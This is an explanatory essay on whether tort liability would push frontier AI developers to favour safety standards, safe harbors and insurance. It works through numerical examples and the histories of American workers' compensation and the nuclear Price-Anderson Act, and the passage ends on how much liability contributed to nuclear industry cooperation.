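# Can legal liability turn AI developers into supporters of safety rules?

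## How liability is supposed to change what companies want from regulation

Legal liability is the obligation to pay for harm done to other people. In the United States, much of it comes from tort law, the mainly judge-made law under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury and collect damages. Tort law already covers companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, as it does other businesses, but lawyers and legislators disagree about how much liability those companies should carry. One political argument for more liability is that if developers had to pay for the catastrophes they cause, they might come to favour safety standards, insurance requirements and, above all, a safe harbor, even though these cost them money. A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard.

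This argument rests on two claims. The first is that a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend more on preventing them. Economists have studied this claim since the early 1970s and know fairly exactly when it fails. The second, about lobbying, is that a company that expects to pay will prefer a safety rule to the lawsuits it would otherwise face. The second claim depends on all the conditions the first requires, plus additional ones.

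### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Negligence is the dominant rule. Shavell (2005) notes in the survey *Liability for Accidents* that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Courts generally also require the activity to be uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018) regards as an error in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

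The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug crew in New York harbor threw off a line between moored barges, and six of them drifted away. One, the Anna C, struck a tanker's propeller, sprang a leak and sank. Nearby tugs could have saved it with their pumps, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. The appeals judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned that a party is at fault if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). He put no numbers into the formula. He held that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to absorb a third of the loss from the sinking.

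Economists read P in the Hand formula as the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of a loss. Suppose a company's activity carries a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss to other people, and a precaution costing $0.5 billion would cut that chance to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. Because the precaution costs less than the $1 billion reduction in expected loss, a company that skips it is negligent under the formula.

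A company rich enough to pay the whole 100 billion would take the precaution under either rule. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 2 billion if it does nothing and 1.5 billion if it takes the precaution (0.5 for the precaution and 1 for the remaining risk). Under negligence, it expects to pay 2 billion if it does nothing and only 0.5 billion if it takes the precaution, because a careful company owes nothing when the accident happens anyway. Shavell gives the general proof, which he credits to earlier work from 1973. The proof assumes that courts set the standard of care correctly and that damages equal the harm.

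Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the risk that remains after a company has taken reasonable care. Under negligence, the careful company still imposes an expected loss of 1 billion on strangers and pays none of it, so it has no reason to ask whether the activity is worth that risk. Shavell calls this the problem of activity levels: a driver who is liable only for careless driving will drive too much. Courts rarely correct for this. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will consider whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or a lighter car would have sufficed. Strict liability gives the company a reason to weigh such choices, because it must pay for the harm it causes even when it has been careful.

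Strict liability also requires less of the court, which must establish the harm and its cause but not what care was due or what care the defendant took. When courts do have to judge care and sometimes get it slightly wrong, Shavell finds, companies tend to take more care than the standard requires, as a margin of safety. Difficulty in proving causation has the opposite effect. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss, so liability gives a company no motive to reduce the risk if it expects the probability that it caused the loss to fall below that threshold in every case.

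### When the company cannot pay

Very few companies could pay 100 billion dollars. A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with 30,000 dollars treats a liability of 100,000 dollars the same as one of 30,000, since no one can collect more than 30,000.

Suppose the company in the example has assets of 10 billion. The precaution still cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, which saves society an expected 1 billion. But the company can lose only 10 billion, so cutting the chance by one percentage point is worth 0.1 billion to it. Because the precaution costs 0.5 billion, the company skips it. Bankruptcy is a real threat that managers might dread, but the company's calculation leaves out the other 90 billion of harm.

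Shavell also found that this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. With these numbers, the precaution pays for itself under strict liability only if the company has more than 50 billion to lose. Under negligence 25 billion is enough, because taking care removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay, whereas under strict liability it removes only half. But Shavell's model treats care as effort, not spending. According to MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002), strict liability can induce more care than negligence when care costs money. One reason is that victims can't collect money the company has already spent on precautions.

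The advantage also depends on courts finding every careless defendant liable. If plaintiffs could prove fault one time in four, even a careless company worth 100 billion would expect to pay only a quarter of 2 billion, or 0.5 billion, which is the price of the precaution. That company would break even on the precaution, and every poorer company would save money by skipping it.

Shavell reviewed several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, criminal penalties and the extension of liability to parent companies or others with money at stake. Safety regulation is the most direct. A company that must take a precaution before it may operate will take it, whatever its assets. But regulation depends on what the regulator knows, and it does not charge the company for the risk that remains. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung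 (2024) apply the same reasoning to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They argue that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms that exceed what the company is worth, and that judges sometimes reduce "enormous" liability even when the defendant could pay more. They conclude that liability can supplement regulation but cannot replace it.

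Safety rules are most valuable where companies are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the full damages they might owe. But liability gives these companies the least reason to accept rules, which is a problem for the argument that liability will lead companies to support regulation.

### When a company prefers a rule to a lawsuit

The lobbying claim has some support in the history of other regulation. *Virtuous Capture* (Wansley 2015) describes how laws that changed interest groups' incentives led to rules on air bags, toxic waste and climate change that powerful industries had earlier blocked. Dominant groups failed to stop the initial laws because they did not foresee their effects. The paper's proposals for repeating this pattern include reforms to tort and insurance law. A statute that made AI developers pay for catastrophes could follow the same pattern if developers then expected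 a safety rule to cost them less than lawsuits.

Whether companies would support a safe harbor, which protects them from liability if they comply with a safety standard, depends on the alternatives. Immunity protects them unconditionally, or on a condition that costs almost nothing to meet. Financially, every company prefers immunity to a safe harbor, because it removes the same liability at little or no cost. A company prefers a safe harbor to open liability only if complying with the standard costs less than the liability it removes. That liability equals the chance of an accident, times the chance that a court makes the company pay, times the smaller of the damages and the company's assets.

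Keep the 2% chance of a 100 billion loss, and let the safe harbor's standard cost 0.3 billion to meet.

| Company's assets | Liability rule | Expected liability removed | Safe harbor at 0.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | Strict liability | 1 billion | Accepts |
| 50 billion | Negligence, fault proven one time in four | 0.25 billion | Refuses |
| 10 billion | Strict liability | 0.2 billion | Refuses |
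| 100 billion or more | Negligence, fault proven one time in four | 0.5 billion | Accepts |

Under strict liability, the break-even point is 15 billion in assets. It rises to 60 billion if a company expects plaintiffs to prove fault only one time in four, as under a weak version of negligence. The company with 50 billion therefore accepts the safety rule under strict liability but opposes it under weak negligence, while the company with 10 billion opposes it under both. The argument predicts support from large companies under stringent liability, and very little from small ones under any liability rule.

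American law is closer to the negligence rows. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. No one knows how likely victims are to prove fault against a developer, but van der Merwe and colleagues list several reasons the odds may be low: a victim of theft may never learn that an AI system was involved, several companies may have contributed to the system, and a court may decide that a criminal's misuse of a model was unforeseeable.

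The table's support for the argument is subject to three qualifications. The first is that a company may hold out for immunity. The 50 billion company under strict liability gains 0.7 billion from the safe harbor (1 billion of liability removed, less 0.3 billion in costs) and would gain the full 1 billion from immunity. If it can campaign for only one of them, and failure leaves it exposed, it should campaign for immunity whenever it puts the chance of success above 70%. Companies, even those with a great deal to lose, therefore have less reason to support a safe harbor when the legislature might plausibly grant immunity.

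If compliance cost only 0.01 billion, every company in the table would accept the safe harbor, but the public might get no safety in return. The safe harbor would then amount to immunity. Even a serious standard has a drawback, because once a company has met it, liability gives it no further reason to improve safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that conditional shields could stop safety practices from improving while the field is still learning what works, though they leave open whether such a shield would be worth having. They do think a broad shield with no conditions would be ill-advised for frontier developers. An industry's support for a safe harbor is therefore weak evidence that liability has done any good unless we know what the standard required.

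Even without a safe harbor, a clear safety regulation can give a company some protection against negligence suits. By default, courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, though not as a complete defense, and they treat a violation as strong evidence of negligence. Under strict liability, compliance offers no such protection because reasonable care is no defense, so a company wants a limit on what it can owe.

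### Insurers, careless rivals and a single standard

Liability can also lead companies to support rules indirectly, for example through insurers. A company that fears lawsuits may buy liability insurance, and the insurer then bears the risk and has reasons to reduce it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the tools insurers use: deductibles, premiums that vary with each customer's risk, inspections, refusal to cover companies that ignore a safety code, and lobbying the government for stricter regulation of the activity they insure. A company that already meets its insurer's conditions would spend little more to comply with a law that imposes similar ones, so it has less reason to oppose that law.

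Moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once an insurer or the state bears the loss, works against this. Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may save money on training. Without the policy, its own $200 million would have been at stake, and it might have trained them better. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that requiring insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot.

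Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to buy full insurance. A fair premium for full cover against the 100 billion loss would be 2 billion. Without insurance, the company with 10 billion in assets expects to lose only 0.2 billion, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The company will not buy the policy voluntarily. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans for frontier AI, points out to readers who prefer insurance to liability that a company with no liability would have no motive to insure.

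Mandatory insurance changes the calculation. If the law makes the 10 billion company insure in full, and the insurer can see whether it has taken the original precaution, then spending 0.5 billion on the precaution cuts the premium by 1 billion, so the company takes it. A safe harbor costing 0.3 billion would now save up to 2 billion in premiums, so a company that refused the bargain in the table would have a strong reason to accept it. This assumes that some insurer would sell the policy at close to a fair price, which is a large assumption for a loss of 100 billion.

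A company may also want regulation to constrain its rivals. If it already pays for a precaution that careless competitors skip, a rule binding on everyone removes their cost advantage at little extra cost to the careful company. The careless rival may also be the judgment-proof one, which liability alone will not deter. van der Merwe and colleagues describe a contagion under competition, in which one developer's irresponsible practices weaken the others' incentives to be responsible. One company's accident can also hurt the others. Trout writes that an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would harm the whole industry's reputation. However, these motives can exist without any threat of lawsuits, and they can be hard to distinguish from a wish to burden smaller competitors with costs that large firms can absorb.

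Companies may also want one predictable standard. Each of the 50 states has its own tort law, so a company that sells nationally may prefer a single federal rule, even a fairly demanding one, to a different jury in every state. The usual way to get one is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. *Supreme Court Preemption*, a study of product liability cases, argues that preemption, properly applied, makes manufacturing more predictable and lets companies set prices based on known risks. Preemption matters enough to business that it has opposed its political allies over it. Greve, in *Business, the states, and federalism's political economy*, describes a fight over a bill to limit federal preemption that set business against state officials and conservative members of Congress.

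Companies that want a single standard may not want a strict one, and preempting state rules without replacing them simply gives companies immunity. The force of the complaint about 50 different laws also depends on the kind of liability. Weil argues that strict liability avoids the patchwork because it doesn't require a list of precautions that could differ from state to state. The company pays for the harm it causes and decides for itself how to avoid it. He probably overstates the point, since states could still differ in how they define harm and in the size of awards. But a company that complains about inconsistent standards of care is complaining about negligence or state regulation, and strict liability would address much of that complaint without a safe harbor.

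### What would count as evidence

Workers' compensation, nuclear power, oil shipping and several other cases provide tests of the argument. In each, a rule followed lawsuits or the fear of them. That order alone proves little, because a disaster can produce lawsuits, public anger and legislation in the same year. Three dates help to separate the effect of lawsuits from that of public anger: when the threat of liability became serious, when the industry changed its position, and when a rule took effect.

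Liability can explain a company's support for a rule only if the company stood to lose more from lawsuits than the rule would cost it. That potential loss depended on how often plaintiffs won, how much the company could pay, and how much of the bill insurers or the state had already taken over. Headline damages and the number of suits filed are therefore poor measures of it.

A company's or industry's position must also have changed after it was exposed to liability. If an industry had wanted federal standards for twenty years before a verdict, the verdict did not cause that support. Position here means what companies did with bills that had a chance of passing, since general praise for regulation does not commit them to anything. The bill's content also matters, because a company that moved from opposing all legislation to demanding immunity has responded to liability without becoming a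 supporter of safety rules.

Where the records allow it, comparing companies is the most informative way to check whether liability changed what they wanted from regulation. If it did, companies with less exposure should have behaved differently from the rest. These include companies with few assets, those operating in states with weaker tort law, and those whose insurance covered everything. If the whole industry moved together regardless of exposure, the cause is more likely to be something that affected all of them.

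Often that something is a scandal, or regulation that companies already expected. A company that expects a legislature to act within the year has good reason to endorse a mild bill to head off a harsh one, even if nobody could sue it. Liability may still have mattered, for instance because trials brought out the documents that caused the scandal. That would be a different mechanism from the one in the table, and it would not depend on whether the company could pay.

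## Workers' compensation: employers who preferred a no-fault scheme to lawsuits

Between 1911 and 1920, most American states replaced lawsuits over workplace injuries with workers' compensation, under which employers pay injured workers set benefits no matter who was at fault. Many employers campaigned for the change even though it raised the average payment to injured workers. Over the previous decade, legislatures and courts had made negligence suits more threatening to employers. Because each state acted separately, economists can check whether the states where employers faced more liability were the first to adopt the scheme.

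### An employer's three defenses

Around 1900, a worker hurt on the job could collect damages only by proving that the employer had been negligent, such as by providing unsafe equipment or failing to warn of a danger. Even a negligent employer could avoid paying by using any of three defenses. Under the fellow-servant rule, the employer owed nothing if another worker had caused the accident, as when a miner propped a roof badly and it fell on a colleague. Under assumption of risk, a worker could not recover damages if he had known of the danger when he took the job, so a steeplejack who fell would probably get nothing. Under contributory negligence, a worker lost his claim if his own carelessness had played a part, as when a motorman took a turn too fast. Progressive reformers began to attack this "unholy trinity" of defenses in the first decade of the twentieth century, according to Witt's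 *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*.

Few disputes reached a judge. In Minnesota, employers and families settled 89% of fatal cases out of court. Lawsuits took up to four years, and witnesses often worked for the employer being sued. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) gathers early surveys of what employers paid the families of men who died at work. More than two in five families received nothing, and the average payment, including those families, was a little over half a year's earnings.

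The law still influenced these settlements, because workers could threaten to sue and the law determined what they could expect to win. Kantor and Fishback (1995), in *Nonfatal Accident Compensation and the Common Law*, studied injuries in Michigan between 1896 and 1903. Workers were more likely to receive some compensation when the injury was severe enough for the expected court award to exceed their legal costs. Weakening employers' legal defenses would therefore cost employers money even in cases that never went to trial.

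### How lawsuits became more threatening

Unions spent years lobbying for laws that would restrict employers' defenses against injury lawsuits. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) counts seven states in 1900 with laws restricting at least one of these defenses in industries other than railroads, 18 by 1907 and 23 by 1911. Some of these laws were compromises. Ohio's 1904 act took away the assumption-of-risk defense from employers who had failed to guard a machine, but it also limited damages to $5,000 for a death and $3,000 for other injuries. Employers agreed to the act because of those limits, so they were already willing to accept wider liability in exchange for a cap on damages.

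In Washington state, the pressure came from judges. The state supreme court ruled in 1902 that an employer who had broken a safety law could not use the assumption-of-risk defense, which argues that the worker had accepted the risk. Lumber companies complained loudly about the courts' extravagance, and the next year the legislature passed a factory inspection act that gave employers something close to a safe harbor. If an employer followed the state labor bureau's recommendations, the bureau would certify the workplace as safe. Employers valued the act because some lower courts then let certified firms use the defense again.

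The protection ended in 1905, when the supreme court interpreted "reasonable" safeguards to mean all the safeguards necessary to prevent accidents, so that any accident was proof that a safeguard had been missing. Employers' liability cases before the court rose from 6 in 1904 to 35 in 1905 and 53 in 1910. By then, liability insurance for even a new, model plant with every safety device cost $1.50 per $100 of payroll, up from 45 cents.

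Ohio's employers had a similar experience after a 1910 law weakened all three defenses. Payments to injured married men in the county around Cleveland rose by about 16%, while an Aetna representative told a state commission that premiums had risen by 100% to 500%. Insurers were presumably charging for what juries might award in future as well as for what injured workers were already receiving, though the commission also heard suspicions that they were profiteering.

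Nationally, state supreme courts heard 154 workplace injury cases in 1900 and 490 in 1911, excluding train accidents. Fishback and Kantor treat this rise as a sign of uncertainty, since both sides usually settle when they can predict how a court will rule. Premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance grew to about three and a half times their 1900 level after inflation. That growth overstates the increase in price because employers also bought more cover.

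### When employers changed their position

The National Civic Federation, which brought together leaders of large corporations and conservative unions, spent much of its time between 1908 and 1910 developing and promoting a workers' compensation bill. The National Association of Manufacturers asked its members in 1910 to provide accident insurance voluntarily, and in 1911 it endorsed workers' compensation. The main union federation, the American Federation of Labor, had switched to supporting workers' compensation in 1909, after finding that the new liability laws still left many injured workers with nothing and that much of the money went to insurers and lawyers.

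Employers came to prefer a no-fault scheme to lawsuits, but they still opposed liability. As late as 1910, the Ohio State Board of Commerce bitterly fought a bill to weaken employers' defenses against workers' lawsuits and asked for a commission to study the system instead.

The timing fits the liability explanation. Employers' exposure to lawsuits became serious between about 1902 and 1907, employers' groups took up no-fault compensation between 1908 and 1911, and the first general laws with much practical effect began operating in 1911, in states including California, New Jersey, Washington and Wisconsin. New York had passed a compulsory law in 1910, but a court struck it down the following year. The manufacturers' endorsement is weaker evidence than the Civic Federation's earlier work. Nine states enacted laws in 1911, and by then an employers' group might have endorsed the scheme simply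 because it expected such laws to pass anyway.

Differences among the states provide a better test. Fishback and Kantor compared conditions around 1910 in states that adopted workers' compensation before 1913 with those in states that waited until after 1916.

| Condition around 1910 | Adopted before 1913 | Adopted after 1916 |
|---|---|---|
| States with a law weakening the defenses | 64% | 25% |
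| Labor force employed in manufacturing | 35.6% | 16.4% |
| Manufacturing workers in establishments with more than 500 workers | 29.5% | 17.9% |
| Index of accident risk in manufacturing | 1.35 | 1.98 |

These averages reflect several influences, so Fishback and Kantor also estimated how much each factor changed a state's chance of adopting the scheme in a given year, holding the others constant. Their data cover each state from the 1909 legislative sessions until it adopted the scheme. A law that weakened the defenses raised the annual chance of adoption by 7.9 percentage points. Growth in supreme court cases and a larger share of liability and accident premiums in the insurance market also raised it. Liability laws that merely restated the existing rules had no such effect. A more dangerous mix of manufacturing industries made little difference either, which counts against the idea that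 accidents and the publicity about them were enough to produce the legislation.

Union strength also contributed to the adoption of workers' compensation, and it had the largest relative effect of any factor in the analysis. States that voted heavily for Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive candidacy in 1912 adopted sooner too. Unions had also lobbied for the liability laws, so a strong labor movement could have produced both the lawsuits and the compensation scheme. The analysis includes union strength as a separate factor, but the measure is inferred from each state's mix of industries, so the estimated effect of liability laws may still include some of the unions' influence.

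Big manufacturers pressed harder for the scheme than small ones did. Fishback and Kantor suggest that the big firms may also have wanted it because higher benefits could raise costs more for their smaller, less productive competitors. Employers worried too about competitors in neighboring states that had not adopted the scheme, but there is no sign that a state was more likely to adopt it after a neighbor did.

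### What each side gave up

New Jersey's 1911 law was a model for many others. If a worker died in an accident, his widow and children received 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks, capped at $3,000 in total, plus $100 for the funeral. For a worker on the national average wage, these payments were worth $1,840 at the time of death, or about two and a half years' income. Before the law, a family could expect about half a year's income and might get nothing. But under the law the worker had given up the right to sue for negligence, so no jury could award the family more.

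In effect, the states replaced negligence with strict liability and a cap on damages. Employers gained immunity from negligence suits but had to compensate workers for every injury. They did not have to meet any safety standard to qualify, so the arrangement was not a safe harbor. In Wisconsin, wage and medical payments to injured workers rose from about 25 cents per $100 of payroll in 1906 to 82 cents in 1913, according to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000).

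Employers could not get this immunity without a statute. Many had tried to have workers sign away their right to sue before any accident happened, but courts generally refused to enforce these contracts, and 28 states had laws against them. New Hampshire's first compensation law let workers choose between the benefits and a lawsuit after an accident, and only 19 employers joined, which shows how much the immunity mattered to employers.

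Legislatures also penalized employers who refused workers' compensation. After the New York court's decision, most states let employers choose between workers' compensation and negligence suits, but employers who chose negligence suits lost all three defenses. Companies that would have preferred free immunity from lawsuits, or the old system with its defenses, could get neither.

Expected costs alone don't explain why employers were willing to pay more on average. One explanation is that they wanted predictable costs, since a large award could hurt a firm badly and the new scheme let it budget for injuries. They may also have compared the scheme with the liability they expected in the future, since the trend was against them. In New York, employers feared that the legislature would pass harsher liability laws, even though unions had won few victories there.

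The other answer is that workers paid for part of their own benefits through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years in coal mining, lumber and the unionized building trades, allowing for changes in prices and other conditions. In their main estimate for coal, hourly earnings fell by 1.72 cents for every extra cent of expected benefits, enough to cover employers' insurance costs of about 1.67 cents for each cent of benefits. The fall in lumber was about 1 cent, and wages in the building trades hardly changed. Most estimates for coal show that nonunion workers lost more than union workers, though one way of fitting the full data shows no clear difference.

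Some employers expected to recover the cost through lower wages. One in Washington told a Seattle newspaper in January 1911 that competition would force firms to take the cost of a proposed contribution "out of [their] employee". Most supporters had good reason not to say so in public. Workers may have gained even where wages fell, because they had found it hard to buy enough accident insurance. But employers gave up less than the benefit schedules suggest, and a company whose accidents injure strangers can't offset the cost of compensation by cutting the victims' wages.

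Conflict over how much to pay injured workers continued despite agreement on the no-fault principle. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* found that employers in dangerous industries held benefits down, while unions and the commissions that ran the scheme pushed them up.

### Premiums and accident rates

Most employers insured their new obligations, so the effect on safety depended partly on how insurers set premiums. Insurers started with an industry's national accident record and adjusted the rate for the generosity of each state's benefits. They then raised or lowered it for each firm after an inspection and, to some extent, according to the firm's own accident record, a practice known as experience rating. For example, a factory with a $200,000 payroll and a base rate of $1.50 per $100 of payroll would pay $3,000 a year, and a 20% surcharge for a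 bad record would add $600. A machine guard that removed the surcharge would save the owner money if it cost less than $600 a year. If every factory in the industry paid the same rate, fitting the guard would not reduce the owner's premiums.

In practice, the adjustments for individual firms were less accurate than those between industries, but they did have some effect. The Stonega Coke and Coal Company in Virginia put more emphasis on safety after the state's law came into force, and mining companies got lower premiums by providing first-aid teams and safety training.

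Research on deaths gives opposite results for different industries. Chelius (1976), whose work Fishback and Kantor review, used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 to study deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87% of which happened in workplaces. He compared each state's death rate with the national rate, allowing for state safety regulations, and found that both workers' compensation and the earlier liability laws reduced these deaths. But when Buffum (1992) reanalyzed the data with other specifications, the effect of workers' compensation was smaller, and he could not rule out that it was zero. Chelius also divided deaths by the size of the labor force, which is a poor measure of how many hours people spent near dangerous machines.

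Fishback's study of coal mining covered the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and controlled for mining regulations, coal prices, the use of cutting machines, strikes and the number of days the mines were open. Workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate and liability laws with a 20% higher rate. A 20% increase meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. Buffum found increases of 19% and 25% using a sample he compiled independently. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, but deaths are harder to hide than injuries.

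Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent accidents cheaply. Factory owners could put guards on blades and gears, and a foreman could check on 60 men in two hours. In a mine, the same number of visits took a day, because the men worked in separate rooms far underground. Miners earned money by the ton, so a man who stopped to prop the roof lost income. Once he could count on compensation for an injury, he had less reason to stop, which is moral hazard on the worker's side. Mine owners found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to hire enough supervisors to prevent them.

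This explanation fits both sets of results, though neither study tested it directly. It also fits Buffum's finding that railroad accidents fell after a 1906 federal law weakened the railroads' defenses without giving them immunity from lawsuits. In those of these industries where researchers studied both liability laws and workers' compensation, deaths changed in the same direction under each. Making employers pay seems to have improved safety where they controlled the danger, whether or not the law also protected them from lawsuits.

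### Accidents that insurers could count

Workplace accidents were common enough for insurers to price. In a year, roughly 2 of every 1,000 manufacturing workers died in an accident, 10 suffered a permanent partial disability such as the loss of a finger, and 120 had a temporary injury long enough to qualify for benefits. Fishback and Kantor calculate from such rates and the benefit schedule that an insurer in New Jersey could expect to pay $8.81 per worker per year, or 1.19% of earnings. An insurer whose estimate was wrong would learn so from the next year's claims.

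Employers could also afford the compensation. A death in New Jersey cost at most $3,100, and an insurer could spread that over thousands of workplaces. Fishback notes in a history of the system that most states let a firm go without insurance only if it passed a financial test, so a firm that might become unable to pay claims had to buy coverage. Workers could therefore be promised certain payment in exchange for their right to sue. An insurer asked to cover a $100 billion AI accident would have no claims record to work from, because no accident of that kind has ever happened.

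## Nuclear power: a liability limit that came with licensing and shared insurance

When American companies first considered building nuclear reactors in the 1950s, insurers had no claims record for them either. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under federal license, but one accident might cost more than any electric utility could pay, and insurers would cover only $60 million of it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, signed into law on September 2, 1957. The act required reactor owners to carry insurance, added a government guarantee, and capped the damages payable for a single accident.

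### Why companies wanted a limit before they built

Without a limit on liability, a utility that built a reactor would have risked its whole business on one plant. Suppliers were arguably in a worse position, because a company that sold only a pump or a pressure vessel could be sued for everything it owned after an accident at a plant it did not run. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the general view from the beginning was that nuclear power could not become a commercial business unless the law limited the liability of both utilities and suppliers.

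Christopher Hanson, then chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, attached a draft report on the act to his *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2021). According to the draft, insurers found reactors hard to cover because losses could be catastrophic, nobody could predict them credibly, and there were few reactors to spread the risk over and little premium income. Insurers responded by forming pools in which each company took a share of the risk, so none would have to pay for an accident alone.

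The 1957 act capped liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurers offered $60 million of coverage, and the government promised up to $500 million more, or 89% of the total. According to the draft attached to Hanson's vote, the act was meant to make sure victims could collect and to remove the threat of enormous claims that deterred private companies from entering the business.

This cap gave careless operators the same limit as careful ones, so it was not a safe harbor. Operators needed a license to run a reactor and therefore had to obey federal safety rules, but those rules would have applied without the cap. In return for the cap, companies accepted compulsory insurance.

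Congress later moved the government's share of the risk to reactor owners. From 1965, any growth in private insurance reduced the government's indemnity. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which owners pay only after an accident. If the damage exceeded the insurance at the plant where it happened, every owner of a large reactor would owe up to $5 million per reactor. The NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982. Eighty payments of $5 million plus $160 million of private insurance came to $560 million, and the government's indemnity for large operating reactors effectively ended after 25 years.

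### Who would pay for an accident now

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out the current requirements. Each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells it, charges a site with a single reactor about $1.1 million a year on average. For damage above $500 million, owners pay retrospective premiums of up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if the money runs short. The scheme covers 94 operating reactors and a closed one in California that still takes part.

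Suppose an accident at one reactor did $50 billion of damage to the public.

| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors, at $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| The same owners, through the 5% surcharge | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | $33.7 billion | $50 billion |

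Two-thirds of the damage lies above the cap. Congress has committed to consider further help after such an accident, but the act does not specify where the money would come from. Victims might also have to wait for compensation below the cap. An owner need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the standard premium could take more than six years to collect.

The owner of the failed reactor pays no more per reactor than any other owner, about $166 million including the surcharge. That is a third of 1% of the damage and less than the owner's insurer pays.

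Claims go through the operator, which is known as channelling. The insurance protects anyone who might be legally liable, including designers and suppliers, so a family living near the plant can claim without first working out whose mistake caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must waive most of its legal defenses. The result is close to strict liability with a cap. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* (2005) describes the limit as something owners receive "in exchange" for their obligations.

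The industry still regards the cap as a prerequisite for building new American reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NRC advised Congress to extend the act by ten years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, welcomed a bill for a 20-year extension. In 2024 Congress extended the act by 40 years, so the government can bring newly licensed reactors into the system until December 31, 2065.

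Some of the newest reactors would have lighter insurance requirements. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts pay no retrospective premiums. They need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers further damage up to the original limit of $560 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists a project in Texas where X-energy plans to build an 80-megawatt design, which falls below that threshold. The NRC has studied whether to require more coverage.

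### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began to melt down. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, which the site's own insurance covered, so other reactor owners did not have to pay retrospective premiums. No accident since then has triggered those premiums.

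Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times as much, and took about 12 years. Owners learned from the accident that they could lose a fortune on a reactor even when they owed the public very little.

Later that year the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice among operators. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) relies on work by Gudgel and Rees, who judged INPO very effective (Rees's 1996 book on the subject is *Hostages of Each Other*). In one case, after a utility ignored warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

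Insurers inspect plants too. American Nuclear Insurers uses specialized engineers and shares their reports and recommendations with the plants it covers. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to join INPO.

NEIL has this power because of a federal rule. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to pay to clean up its own site, so it made owners insure against that cost. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and NEIL is the only company that sells this insurance. A utility that left INPO would therefore risk losing insurance that the NRC requires. That insurance covers damage to the utility's own plant, so this pressure to stay in INPO does not depend on liability to the public.

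### How much liability contributed

Retrospective premiums gave owners a financial stake in one another's safety, but in 1979 the stake was only $5 million per reactor. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, nine years after the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Fear of a large shared bill cannot explain why operators started cooperating, though it may have helped to keep them cooperating.

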